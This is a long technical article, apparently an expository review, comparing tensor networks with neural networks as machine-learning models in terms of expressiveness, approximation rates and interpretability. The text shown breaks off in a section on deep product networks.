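# Tensor networks as machine-learning models: how expressive they are compared with neural networks, and whether their structure makes them transparent

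## What a tensor network is and how it becomes a learning model

A tensor network represents a function of many variables as a collection of small arrays of numbers, multiplied together and summed over the indices they share. Physicists developed much of the theory because describing the state of a quantum system with many particles takes exponentially many numbers, and a network of small arrays can need far fewer. Numerical mathematicians arrived at the same constructions independently. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained tensor networks on data as an alternative to neural networks.

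Advocates of tensor networks claim that they approximate functions about as well as some neural networks do, and that they remain open to exact mathematical analysis, whereas neural networks are mostly opaque. In *Approximation with Tensor Networks. Part I*, the mathematicians Ali and Nouy (2020) make both claims more carefully. They write that tensor networks are much easier to handle, on paper and on a computer, and that their simpler architecture seems to lose nothing compared with one family of neural networks when the target function is smooth in the classical sense. They still expect the two kinds of model to differ a good deal on other functions.

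### Small arrays in a chain

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a colour photograph stored as height by width by colour has three. Contracting two tensors means multiplying them and summing over an index they share. Matrix multiplication, C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj, is a contraction over k that leaves the indices i and j. A tensor network is a set of small tensors with a fixed pattern of contractions between them. Each shared index is called a bond, and the number of values it takes is its bond dimension. The bond dimension sets the size of the small tensors and limits how strongly the inputs on one side of the bond can interact with those on the other.

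Take the function f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. It equals a row vector times a matrix times a column vector:

f = [x₁, 1] · diag(x₂, x₂) · [1, x₃]ᵀ

Here diag(x₂, x₂) is the 2×2 matrix with x₂ twice on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the first two factors gives [x₁x₂, x₂], and multiplying the result by the third gives x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. Each variable appears in its own factor, and neighbouring factors share an index with two values, so both bonds have dimension 2.

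A bond can be no smaller than the rank across its cut, which is the fewest product terms needed to write the function when its variables are split into two groups. Between x₁ and the other two variables, two terms are enough, since f = x₁·(x₂) + 1·(x₂x₃). If f were a single product g(x₁)·h(x₂, x₃), the ratio of f at x₁ = 0 to f at x₁ = 1 would be constant, but it is x₃/(1 + x₃), so the rank is 2. Swapping x₁ and x₃ leaves f unchanged, so the rank at the other cut is also 2, and neither bond can be smaller than 2.

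The rank across a cut is the smallest bond dimension possible there, so no chain with the variables in this order can have smaller bond dimensions than the one above. Putting x₂ first does slightly better, because f = x₂·(x₁ + x₃) and the first bond then needs a dimension of only 1. The order of the variables is therefore a modeling choice.

With more variables, the chain gets longer. The first factor is a row vector, the last is a column vector, and each factor between them is a matrix whose entries depend on one variable. Physicists call this a matrix product state (MPS), and numerical mathematicians call it a tensor train. The other common loop-free design is the tree tensor network, which puts the inputs at the leaves. A three-index tensor T combines the vectors u and v from two neighbouring leaves into a new vector with entries h_k = Σ_ij T_ijk u_i v_j. Another tensor merges that vector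 with its neighbour, and so on up to the root. An MPS is the special case in which the tree takes in one new variable at a time.

### From an image to a prediction

Unlike the example f, which was given in advance, a learning model needs adjustable weights. The usual method comes from *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks* (Stoudenmire and Schwab, 2016), which classifies images of handwritten digits shrunk to 14×14 pixels. The method turns each pixel's grey value x, between 0 for white and 1 for black, into a vector of two features, (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)). A white pixel becomes (1, 0) and a black one (0, 1). The method then takes the tensor product of all 196 vectors, which consists of every product that picks one feature from each pixel. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these products, and the model predicts the class whose score has the largest magnitude.

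Such a model is linear in the products and very nonlinear in the pixels. For a purely black-and-white image exactly one of the products is nonzero, so the score is one entry of the weight tensor, and an unrestricted weight tensor could give every possible black-and-white image its own arbitrary score. Grey values are less free. If all pixels but one stay fixed, the score can depend on the remaining pixel only as a·cos(πx/2) + b·sin(πx/2). (The function f fits the same recipe with the features 1 and x. Its weight tensor has 2×2×2 = 8 entries, of which two are 1 and six are 0.)

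With 196 pixels, two features per pixel and ten classes, the full weight tensor has 10 × 2¹⁹⁶ entries, about 10⁶⁰, which is more than any computer can store. Stoudenmire and Schwab therefore represent the weight tensor as an MPS. With a bond dimension of 100, each pixel's tensor has 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 entries. The whole chain has roughly 4 million, including the extra entries from an index for the ten classes on one of the tensors.

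Any tensor can be written exactly as an MPS if the bond dimension is large enough, but for a generic tensor of this size it would have to reach 2⁹⁸ in the middle of the chain. Fixing the bond dimension at 100 therefore restricts the model, and assumes that the useful classifiers are among the tiny fraction of weight tensors with low rank across every cut. Theorems support the corresponding assumption for some quantum systems, but nobody has a comparable theorem for photographs. Bañuls (2022), in *Tensor Network Algorithms*, describes how the low-energy states of many one-dimensional quantum systems have limited correlations across any cut.

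### Singular values and truncation

The error from limiting a bond to dimension χ can be calculated with a singular value decomposition. Cutting the chain at that bond separates the indices into a left group and a right group, so the weight tensor can be arranged as a matrix with one row for each combination of left indices and one column for each combination of right indices. The decomposition of this matrix is a sum of terms s_a u_a v_aᵀ, where the singular values s_a are non-negative and the vectors u_a are orthonormal (mutually perpendicular and of length one), as are the vectors v_a. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the weight tensor across the cut. Truncation keeps the χ largest singular values and drops the rest. This gives the closest matrix of rank χ, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the dropped values.

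For f, the two singular values at the first cut are 1 and 1, and dropping either loses half of the squared weight. If the function is instead x₁x₂ + 0.1·x₂x₃, they are 1 and 0.1, and dropping the smaller one removes the second term and loses about one per cent of the squared weight.

Truncating a chain at every bond produces a total squared error of at most twice the sum of the squared singular values discarded across the bonds, a bound given in Schollwöck's *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010). This is an advantage over pruning a neural network, where one usually measures the error by running the smaller network. But the bound applies to the entries of the weight tensor. It carries over directly to the values of the function only if the features are orthonormal as functions of the input, and Stoudenmire and Schwab point out that the cosine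 and sine features above are not. The bound also counts errors on images that never occur as much as errors on real ones.

Physicists summarise the singular values at a cut in one number, the entanglement entropy. Dividing each squared singular value by the sum of the squares gives fractions p_a that add up to one, and the entropy is −Σ p_a log₂ p_a. It is zero when only one singular value is nonzero and reaches its maximum, log₂ χ, when all χ of them are equal. For f it is 1 bit, and for the version with the coefficient 0.1 about 0.08 bits. High entropy requires a large bond dimension, while low entropy usually permits a small one. Schollwöck notes that one can construct exceptions to the low-entropy rule, because a long tail of small singular values adds little to the entropy but may still matter for accuracy.

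Training can use the same decomposition. Stoudenmire and Schwab merge two neighbouring tensors in the chain and adjust the merged tensor with a gradient step that reduces the classification error. They then split it again by a singular value decomposition, keep the largest singular values, and move on to the next pair, sweeping back and forth along the chain. Each bond dimension grows or shrinks with the number of large singular values at that bond, so the model's capacity adjusts locally during training. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of pixels and the number of training images, and with the cube of the bond dimension.

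### Gauge freedom and canonical form

The small tensors are a poor guide to what a model computes, because different sets of them can give exactly the same overall function. One can insert an invertible matrix X followed by its inverse between any two neighbouring tensors, then absorb X into the left tensor and the inverse into the right one. This changes the small tensors but not the function, a property called gauge freedom. In the worked example, let X have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first factor [x₁, 1] becomes [x₁, x₁ + 1], the middle factor becomes the matrix with rows (x₂, −x₂) and (0, x₂), and the product is still x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. The second value of the first bond has changed from 1 to x₁ + 1, so the label "the constant" would no longer be correct for it.

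So interpreting the individual tensors requires first choosing a standard set among the equivalent ones, called a canonical form. For a chain, a sequence of singular value decompositions from both ends produces this form. It makes the tensors on each side of a chosen bond orthonormal and places the singular values on that bond. Bañuls explains that this works for every loop-free network because cutting one bond splits the network in two, so the singular values at that bond depend only on the overall tensor and not on which equivalent set represents it. In a network with loops, cutting one bond leaves the two sides connected by another path, and the construction generally fails.

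In the orthonormal form, the tensors on the two sides of a bond project the vector of 2¹⁹⁶ products onto a small number of learned features, and the tensor in the centre computes the decision from these features alone. This interpretation comes from Stoudenmire and Schwab and has shaped much of the later work. They compare the arrangement to the hidden layer of a shallow neural network.

A canonical form still leaves some choices open. The sign of each feature is arbitrary, and when two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two features is equally valid. Both singular values of the function f are 1, so the canonical form doesn't determine whether to use the features x₁ and 1 or the features (x₁ + 1)/√2 and (x₁ − 1)/√2, although most people would find the first pair easier to talk about.

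Gauge freedom is less of a problem in other formats. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts formats that have gauge freedom with the canonical polyadic decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of product terms. Under mild conditions, these terms are unique up to order and scale, which makes them better candidates for interpretation. However, finding the smallest number of terms is computationally hard, and a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist.

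*Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026) reviews proposals to use gauge freedom for privacy, by randomly scrambling the small tensors so that they leak less about the training data. It acknowledges that scrambling makes the internal structure harder to interpret. Privacy and interpretability can still be compatible in a chain or a tree, because anyone with the scrambled tensors can compute the canonical form.

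### Why chains and trees are cheap and loops are not

Evaluating an MPS on one input means carrying a vector along the chain from the left end and multiplying it by one small matrix at a time. With a bond dimension of χ, each step takes about χ² multiplications. A neural network also needs little computation to evaluate one input, but the two models differ in how much they need to answer questions about all inputs at once.

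Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the question is the average of f. The direct way evaluates f on all eight combinations. The short way replaces each variable in the matrix product by its average, ½:

[½, 1] · diag(½, ½) · [1, ½]ᵀ = ½

This gives the right answer in one pass along the chain. Each variable occurs in only one factor, so the distributive law lets us sum over that variable inside its factor. With 196 black-and-white pixels, this replaces about 10⁵⁹ evaluations with 196 small averages. The same method works on trees, going from the leaves to the root. A similar pass computes the squared length of the whole weight tensor, or its inner product with the tensor of another MPS, in about N·d·χ³ steps for N variables with d features each, whereas direct calculation would need d^N steps.

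Loops make exact contraction much harder. In a square grid, the natural layout for an image, every tensor is joined to its neighbours above, below, left and right. *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) observes that contracting these tensors in any order produces an intermediate object whose number of open indices grows with the side of the grid. If each index takes χ values, the object has on the order of χ^L entries for a grid of side L. With a bond dimension χ of 10, a 14×14 grid requires roughly 10¹⁴ numbers. Chains and trees avoid this growth because a single bond connects the finished part to the rest. Exact contraction of arbitrary networks belongs to a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method, so users of grids rely on approximations. These trade accuracy for speed, and according to *A Block Belief-Propagation Algorithm for the Contraction of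 Tensor-Networks* (2026), no single algorithm is best.

Whether an analysis that is possible on paper is also feasible in practice thus depends on the shape of the network. One can infer very little about how much computation is needed just from knowing that a model is a tensor network.

### Where neural networks differ

An ordinary feed-forward neural network alternates between applying a linear map plus a constant shift and passing every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation. The most common choice in textbooks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A tensor network has no activation step and uses only multiplication and addition.

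That difference blocks the shortcut, because sums can't be moved through a ReLU as they can through products. Suppose a single ReLU unit outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂), and two fair coin flips set each variable to 0 or 1. The output is 1 in one case out of four, so its average is ¼, but replacing both variables with their average, ½, gives 0.

Still, tensor networks and neural networks overlap. Ali and Nouy point out that a tree tensor network is a feed-forward neural network that multiplies signals where a standard network applies an activation. Its bond dimensions give the numbers of neurons, and the entries of its small tensors are the weights. An MPS likewise corresponds to a simple recurrent network, which reads its inputs one by one and updates a hidden vector that is passed along the chain.

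A stricter limitation of the models described so far is that each input enters only once. A chain built on the features 1 and x cannot produce x₁², because x₁ occurs in only one factor. Neural networks routinely reuse intermediate results. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, passes overlapping patches of each layer to the next, so most values feed several later calculations. Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures*, prove that a tensor network cannot copy an intermediate vector, and get round this by duplicating the input. Whenever the original network would reuse a value, the tensor network recomputes it in a separate branch from another copy of the data. This method turns convolutional networks with overlapping patches and recurrent networks with several layers into tensor networks, provided that their nonlinearities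 are polynomials.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) build a whole architecture on the same idea in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Each layer is bilinear, meaning that it applies two linear maps to the same input vector and multiplies the results entry by entry. With L layers, the network computes polynomials of degree up to 2^L and unfolds into a tree with 2^L copies of the input at its leaves (eight for three layers). Branches at the same level share weights, so the number of parameters does not grow with the number of branches.

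This wider usage covers most of the recent interpretability work, but it weakens the guarantees for chains and trees in two ways. First, an average over real inputs has to keep all the copies of one input equal. Tying two leaves of a tree together creates a loop, so the distributive shortcut no longer applies without changes. Second, the canonical form describes the tree as a function of eight independent inputs, while the actual model is the special case where all eight are equal. Different trees can share that special case. For example, multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃x₄ gives the same polynomial, x₁x₂x₃x₄, as multiplying x₁x₃ by x₂x₄, but the two trees have different features at their middle bonds.

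### Three senses of transparency

Writers on tensor networks use "interpretable" for several distinct properties. The review by Valverde and colleagues covers three of them: features that one can trace through a tree, entropies that one can read off a bond, and exact scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction.

Exact computability means that specified questions about a model, such as what f averages over coin flips, can be answered exactly with a feasible amount of computation. A model can have this property for one question and lack it for another. The distribution of the inputs also matters, because the shortcut above relied on the inputs being independent.

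A canonical decomposition splits a model into parts that do not depend on arbitrary choices of parameters. Two people who represent the same function with different small tensors will compute the same parts, apart from signs and ties. A chain or a tree in canonical form has such a decomposition at every bond.

A model is legible to humans if a person can say what its parts do and predict its output from them. A short, correct and legible description of f is that x₂ switches the sum x₁ + x₃ on and off. This description comes from the factorisation x₂·(x₁ + x₃), which separates x₂ from x₁ and x₃. Neither bond of the original chain splits the variables this way, so neither shows the description.

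The gap between the second and third senses is much larger in a model of realistic size. At the middle bond of the 196-pixel classifier, the canonical form supplies up to 100 features for the left half of the chain, ranked by their singular values. Each feature is a weighted sum of 2⁹⁸ products of pixel features. The ranking is exact, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can say what the thirty-seventh feature, for example, responds to. Only a test with people or with predictions could settle that, and Valverde and colleagues find that the field has no standard measure or protocol for such a test.

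## Approximating smooth and compositional functions

The claim that tensor networks approximate functions about as well as neural networks rests mainly on theorems from approximation theory, which studies how small a model's error can be when the target function is fully known and the number of parameters is limited. The theory does not cover noisy data or training, so its results describe what a model could represent, and a trained model may do worse.

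### Rates and smoothness

A method approximates a function at rate α if its best error with n parameters is at most C·n^(−α) for some constant C. Doubling the number of parameters halves this bound at rate 1 and quarters it at rate 2.

The highest possible rate depends on how smooth the function is. A Sobolev space of order s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite average size. Besov spaces extend this to fractional orders by using differences instead of derivatives. One shifts the function by a small distance h, subtracts the original, and repeats this more than s times. If the average size of the result shrinks at least as fast as h^s, the function has Besov smoothness s. A step from 0 to 1 has smoothness ½ when the average is a root mean square, because the shift changes the function by 1 on an interval of length h and nowhere else, so the root mean square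 of the change is √h.

Classical methods cut the domain into cells and fit a polynomial in each. With n equal cells in D dimensions, and polynomials of high enough degree, the error falls at rate s/D for functions with Besov smoothness s, and only for those. Ali and Nouy (2021) measure tensor networks against this equivalence in *Approximation with Tensor Networks. Part III*. For the step function, equal cells achieve only rate ½, because the cell that contains the jump always has a large error. If the cells can differ in size, two of them reproduce the step exactly. This approach, called nonlinear approximation, achieves the rate s/D under a weaker condition, which measures smoothness by an average that gives less weight to isolated jumps and peaks.

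The division by D is costly. Reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−D/s) parameters. With s = 2 and ε = 0.01 this is 10^D, so a function of one variable needs about 10 parameters, a function of ten variables 10 billion, and a function of the 196 pixels in Stoudenmire and Schwab's images 10¹⁹⁶. This exponential growth is the curse of dimensionality. A cleverer model cannot remove it as long as smoothness is all that one knows about the function. Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks*, point out that the classical smoothness classes have lower bounds on the error that apply to every method. (Deep networks can slightly beat the classical rates on some of these classes, but only if the choice of parameters may be unstable.)

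### Turning a number into a tensor

A function of one variable seems to leave a tensor network nothing to do, since there is no second variable to separate from the first. Digit encoding supplies the missing variables. Ali and Nouy write a number x between 0 and 1 in binary as

x = i₁/2 + i₂/4 + … + i_d/2^d + y/2^d

where each digit i is 0 or 1, and y, also between 0 and 1, gives the position of x inside the small cell that the digits pick out. For example, 0.8125 is 0.1101 in binary. The function f(x) becomes a function of d digits and y, which is a tensor with one index per digit if f is constant in each cell. The same works in any other base. The early digits locate x roughly and the later ones refine the position, so the chain runs from coarse to fine.

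This encoding preserves distances, so the mean squared error over the tensor's entries equals that of the function. The truncation bound for chains therefore applies directly to the function's values, but it does not apply directly to them with the cosine and sine features of the image classifier.

Take f(x) = x² and cut the chain after any digit. Let a be what the digits on the left contribute to x and b what the digits on the right contribute, so that x = a + b. Then

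x² = a²·1 + 2a·b + 1·b²

Each of the three terms is a function of the left digits times a function of the right digits, so the rank is at most 3 at every cut.

A chain that achieves this carries the vector (1, a, a²) from left to right. If the next digit adds t to a, the new vector is (1, a + t, a² + 2ta + t²). Every new entry is a linear combination of the old ones, with coefficients that depend only on t, so a 3×3 matrix can perform the update. For x = 0.75, or 0.11 in binary, the vector goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, ½, ¼) and then to (1, ¾, 9/16), whose last entry is x². Each digit needs two such matrices, one for 0 and one for 1, so it adds 18 numbers to the chain. A table that lists x² at every point the digits can distinguish doubles in size with each digit. For twenty digits, the chain needs about 360 numbers and the table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries.

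Ali and Nouy (2020) prove in *Approximation with Tensor Networks. Part II* that a polynomial of degree m has ranks of at most m + 1, so storing it takes about 2(m + 1)² numbers per binary digit. They also prove that for analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point, the error with n parameters is at most C·ρ^(−n^(1/3)) for some ρ above 1. This bound eventually falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

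### The same parabola from a ReLU network

Deep ReLU networks are similarly efficient. Daubechies and colleagues credit the mathematician Dmitry Yarotsky with the proof that they approximate powers of x with exponential efficiency. Yarotsky's construction for x² uses the hat function H, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Two ReLU units compute it, since H(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). Now let q(x) = x − x². Checking each half of the interval separately gives

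q(x) = ¼·H(x) + ¼·q(H(x))

Substituting this formula into itself repeatedly gives q(x) = H(x)/4 + H(H(x))/16 + H(H(H(x)))/64 + …, and x² = x − q(x). Each layer of the network applies H once more and adds the next term. After m layers the error is at most 1/4^(m+1), because q never exceeds ¼.

The output after m layers consists of 2^m straight segments whose ends lie on the parabola. With nine layers, there are 512 segments and the error is below one in a million. A fully connected network with nine hidden layers of four units each is large enough to produce this output, and has 173 parameters by the formula of Daubechies and colleagues. A chain can produce exactly the same segments from nine binary digits if its output may depend linearly on y, and it needs at most 166 parameters by Ali and Nouy's bound. Both counts could be reduced, so the small difference between them is not meaningful.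 More importantly, both models need a fixed number of extra parameters for each fourfold reduction in error.

The comparison leaves out the work of computing the digits of x, which the chain takes as input, whereas the network takes x itself. Ali and Nouy treat this encoding as a preprocessing step, which a neural network could also perform. Numbers just below and just above ½ are close together but have completely different digits, so the format does not guarantee a continuous output, although the exact coefficients for x² produce one.

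### Rates for whole classes of smooth functions

Ali and Nouy extend the argument from one parabola to a whole smoothness class by using splines, piecewise polynomials that classical theorems show to be optimal. They write the splines as chains and count the numbers needed. A function with a good spline approximation of a certain size therefore also has a good chain approximation, whose size they can bound.

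Chains achieve the optimal rate for Sobolev functions of one variable, whatever their order, which piecewise polynomials of a fixed degree cannot do. Ordinary piecewise constant approximation, for instance, generally has a rate no better than 1, however smooth the function is. A chain can reach higher rates even when its output is constant in each cell, because each extra digit adds little to its size. It can approximate a polynomial of higher degree by using finer cells, as in the example of x², and the number of digits required grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. One therefore doesn't need to know how smooth the function is in order to choose a suitable method.

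The third part of the series extends this to several variables and three kinds of smoothness. Isotropic smoothness is the same in every direction, while anisotropic smoothness differs between directions. Mixed smoothness is a stronger condition that also limits derivatives taken in several variables at once, and its optimal rate is s instead of s/D, up to logarithmic factors. Ali and Nouy obtain optimal or nearly optimal rates for all three and call the expressivity of tensor networks "comparable" with that of deep ReLU networks. They base this comparison on published rates for ReLU networks, not on converting one kind of model into the other.

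Similar results on smooth functions are fairly weak evidence that tensor networks and neural networks are alike, because both come close to a limit that applies to all methods, and so do splines. Daubechies and colleagues have a similar reservation about neural network theory, where several theorems show that networks do as well as polynomials or wavelets but not that they do better.

The optimal rates also depend on how one counts parameters. In nonlinear approximation, the spline is a sum of n bumps with different widths and positions. Each bump is a chain with small bond dimensions. Adding the chains places their matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix, so the bond dimension grows to about n. Each matrix then has about n² entries, of which only about n are nonzero. If every entry counts, the chain uses about n² numbers to reach the error that the splines reach with n, which halves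 the rate. Counting only the nonzero entries restores a nearly optimal rate.

For approximation on a fixed grid the loss is smaller. Ali and Nouy find that sparsity brings no benefit there if the smoothness is isotropic. For anisotropic and mixed smoothness, their bounds for dense tensors give a rate between half the optimum and the full optimum, depending on the dimension. (Counting only neurons, which means adding up the bond dimensions, can give twice the optimal rate, but this count reflects neither storage nor computation.)

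A best approximation may not exist among sparse chains of limited size, although one does exist among dense chains for suitable measures of error. The number of zeros also depends on the choice of gauge, so the canonical form may not be the sparse form that achieves the better rate.

For functions of several variables, Ali and Nouy take the first digit of every variable, then the second digit of every variable, and so on. With this order, the sum of two models of size n has size at most c·n, and much of their theory depends on this property. If all the digits of one variable came before those of the next, they could guarantee only a size proportional to n². However, the order they chose is poorly suited to keeping the variables separate, and c can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

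The curse of dimensionality remains in all of these results. It affects the rates and constants for isotropic and anisotropic smoothness, and the constants and logarithmic factors for mixed smoothness.

Those logarithmic factors can be very large. In *Approximation by tree tensor networks in high dimensions*, Bachmayr, Nouy and Schneider (2021) study trees in which every tensor joins two branches. They show that, for a function of d variables with mixed smoothness s, about ε^(−3/(2s))·log(1/ε)^(3(d−2)) numbers are enough to reach accuracy ε, apart from a constant that may grow exponentially with d. With d = 10, s = 2 and ε = 0.01, the first factor is about 32 and the second is nearly 10¹⁶. The corresponding bound for ordinary Sobolev smoothness is 10¹⁰, so the better rate does not give a better guarantee at this accuracy. For ordinary smoothness, the tree's shape does not affect the exponent,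 and a single large tensor that joins all the variables does as well as a deep tree.

### Functions with no smoothness

A chain can also represent some very rough functions with few parameters, so a small parameter count does not show that a function is smooth. For example, the function that returns the twentieth binary digit of x jumps more than a million times between 0 and 1. But it depends on only one digit, so every bond has dimension 1 and the chain needs just 40 numbers. Moving to the twenty-first digit doubles the number of jumps and adds two numbers.

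Ali and Nouy use a similar example, a product of sawtooth functions, to prove that the classes of functions that chains approximate at a given rate are not contained in any Besov space. This is mainly due to depth, which for a chain means the number of digits. In the one-variable case, they show that a function in these classes has no guaranteed smoothness unless the depth is limited.

Deep ReLU networks have the same ability. Applying the hat function m times gives a sawtooth with 2^(m−1) teeth, and a network can compute it with a size proportional to m. Daubechies and colleagues show that, for self-similar functions of this kind, the error of deep networks decreases exponentially with the number of parameters, while the error of a classical method, piecewise linear approximation with freely placed breakpoints, decreases only polynomially.

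This shared ability is stronger evidence that the two models are alike than their agreement on smooth functions, because splines lack it. The models still aren't equivalent, since some functions are easy to approximate with one and hard with the other. In the first part of their series, Ali and Nouy call it an open question, for both models, which structures beyond classical smoothness allow efficient approximation.

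### Functions composed of simpler functions

Escaping the curse of dimensionality requires a stronger assumption than ordinary smoothness. One such assumption is that the function is a composition of functions with few inputs, for example

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = g(h(x₁, x₂), k(x₃, x₄))

Functions like this can describe a simulation in which the outputs of some components are the inputs of others. Mhaskar and Poggio proved that neural networks can approximate them without the curse of dimensionality, and Bachmayr and colleagues prove a similar result for tree tensor networks. The composition forms a tree with L levels. Each component function has two inputs, one output and s bounded derivatives, and a change in its input changes its output by at most B times as much. For an error of ε, the following numbers of coefficients are enough, apart from constant factors:

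- tree tensor network: L³·B^(3L)·ε^(−3/s)
- neural network: L·B^L·ε^(−2/s)

The bound for trees also has a factor polynomial in the number of variables and, in some versions, logarithms of ε. The bound for neural networks assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU.

The proof for trees bounds the bond dimension needed at each branch. In the example, f depends on x₁ and x₂ only through the single number t = h(x₁, x₂). Each fixed choice of x₃ and x₄ gives a smooth function of t. One can choose r functions of t whose combinations approximate all of these functions with an error of about r^(−s). A bond dimension of about ε^(−1/s) is therefore enough for an error of ε at this branch, and the exponent would be the same if the branch had a hundred variables.

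The two exponents differ because a neural network can pass on the number t itself, whereas a tensor network passes on r features of it. A tensor that combines two branches and passes on the result has three indices, and therefore r³, or ε^(−3/s), entries. A neural network only has to approximate each function of two inputs, which takes ε^(−2/s) parameters.

In the simplest version of the construction, each index value stands for a small interval, and the tensor for h is nonzero only at the cells of a three-dimensional grid that the graph of h passes through. Each pair of input intervals has one output interval, so only r² of the r³ entries are nonzero. As with the sums of bumps, part of the disadvantage comes from including the zero entries in the count.

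For s = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.01, and with the constants left out, the two bounds give these numbers of coefficients:

| | B = 1 | B = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree tensor network | 125,000 | 4.1 billion |
| Neural network | 500 | 16,000 |

A balanced tree with five levels has 32 inputs, for which the estimate based on smoothness alone is 10³². The bounds for both models are far smaller, but the bound for trees is 250 times the bound for neural networks when B = 1, and 256,000 times when B = 2. The ratio increases sharply because errors can grow by a factor of B at every level, and the bound for trees contains the third power of this growth.

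Both formulas are upper bounds with unspecified constants, and a better proof could lower either of them, so these figures do not show that trees need so many more parameters. Mhaskar and Poggio assumed that B is at most 1, so the dependence on B in the second formula comes from the restatement of their result by Bachmayr and colleagues.

When B is above 1, the factor B^(3L) grows exponentially with the tree's depth L. A balanced tree over d variables has about log₂ d levels, so the factor grows only polynomially with d. A chain that adds one new variable at each step has d − 1 levels, so the factor grows exponentially with d. With 32 variables and B = 2, the factor is 32,768 for the balanced tree and 2⁹³, or about 10²⁸, for the chain.

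The tree must also match the function. Bachmayr and colleagues fix the tree in advance and assume that the function is composed in the same way. If a branch contains x₁ and x₃ instead of x₁ and x₂, the function no longer depends on the branch through a single number, and the bound on the bond dimension rises from ε^(−1/s) to ε^(−2/s), or from 10 to 100 with the values above. For a branch with an arbitrary 16 of the 32 variables, the general bound is 10¹⁶. The neural network in the theorem also matches the composition, but a large fully connected network includes every such arrangement as a special case with some weights set to zero. A tensor network with a fixed tree does not include the other arrangements in this way, and for data such as photographs the right tree is usually unknown.

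### From existence to a trained model

The theorems do not cover every model called a tensor network. Stoudenmire and Schwab's classifier has only two features per pixel, which limits how the score can depend on any one grey value, and a larger bond dimension does not relax this limit. Ali and Nouy's chains can approximate far more functions of each variable because they can always use more digits, so their approximation rates do not apply to the classifier.

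Even for the models they cover, the theorems establish only that a good approximation exists. Daubechies and colleagues distinguish this from fitting a model to data, where one has a limited number of often noisy observations and cannot evaluate the function at arbitrary points.

Tensor networks have an advantage when the whole tensor is available. The review *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) describes approximation in tree formats as tractable and well-posed, with stable algorithms based on the singular value decomposition. Learning even a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But compressing a known tensor is a different task from fitting a model to examples. A tensor-network image classifier also has to be fitted to examples, because nobody has the 10⁶⁰ entries of its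 ideal weight tensor. Gradient training then has no general guarantee of finding the approximations that the theorems prove exist.

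## Which functions each kind of model represents cheaply

Approximation rates don't determine how large a model must be to represent a function exactly. For a chain, this size depends on the function's rank across each cut. The rank is the smallest possible bond dimension at that cut, and a single chain can reach this minimum at every cut at once.

### Comparing two strings

Let x and y be strings of 20 bits, and let E(x, y) be 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a chain reads all of x and then all of y. Cutting the chain between x and y gives a matrix with one row for each x and one column for each y. This is the identity matrix, whose rank is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so the middle bond needs that many values. In effect, the bond has to carry all of x, since x and y could differ in any bit. All the singular values equal 1, so truncating the bond to half its dimension loses half of the squared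 weight.

The bits can instead alternate, in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. E is a product of 20 tests, one for each pair. Inside a pair, the bond carries one bit, so it needs two values. Between pairs, it carries a single number, which is 1 if every pair so far has matched and 0 otherwise. Each of the 40 tensors has four entries, so the chain has 160.

A small neural network computes E in either order. Read both strings as binary numbers and let D be their difference. Then

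ReLU(D + 1) − 2·ReLU(D) + ReLU(D − 1)

is 1 when D = 0 and 0 for every other whole number. This takes one hidden layer with three units and 126 parameters. Changing the order of the inputs only changes the order of the weights.

With the variables in the first order, the chain needs many parameters because a single bond must carry all the information across the cut, so that bond needs 2²⁰ values. A tensor network that joins each xᵢ directly to its partner yᵢ has 20 two-valued bonds across the same cut, which together provide the same capacity. The number of parameters therefore depends on both the order of the variables and the shape of the network.

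Some functions require a chain with a large bond dimension, whatever the order of the variables. For example, a function can take one bit for each vertex of a fixed 100-vertex graph and equal 1 if an even number of edges have both ends set to 1, and −1 otherwise. Its rank across a cut is 2^k, where k is the rank, modulo 2, of the table of edges between the two halves. In nearly all graphs this table is close to full rank for every choice of halves, so the middle bond needs at least 2⁴⁰ values in any order. A ReLU network needs about 2,500 units to detect the edges with both ends set to 1, since ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) is 1 only if both bits are 1. It can then determine whether the number of these edges is even by applying the hat function from Yarotsky's construction 13 times.

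### Deep product networks need very wide shallow ones

The best-known theorems on depth also use a cut through alternating positions. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) studies convolutional arithmetic circuits, which are convolutional networks that only add and multiply. The network splits an image into N patches and computes M features of each. Every hidden layer then computes several weighted sums, called channels, at each location and merges neighbouring locations by multiplying their values. An ordinary convolutional network would take the maximum or the average instead.

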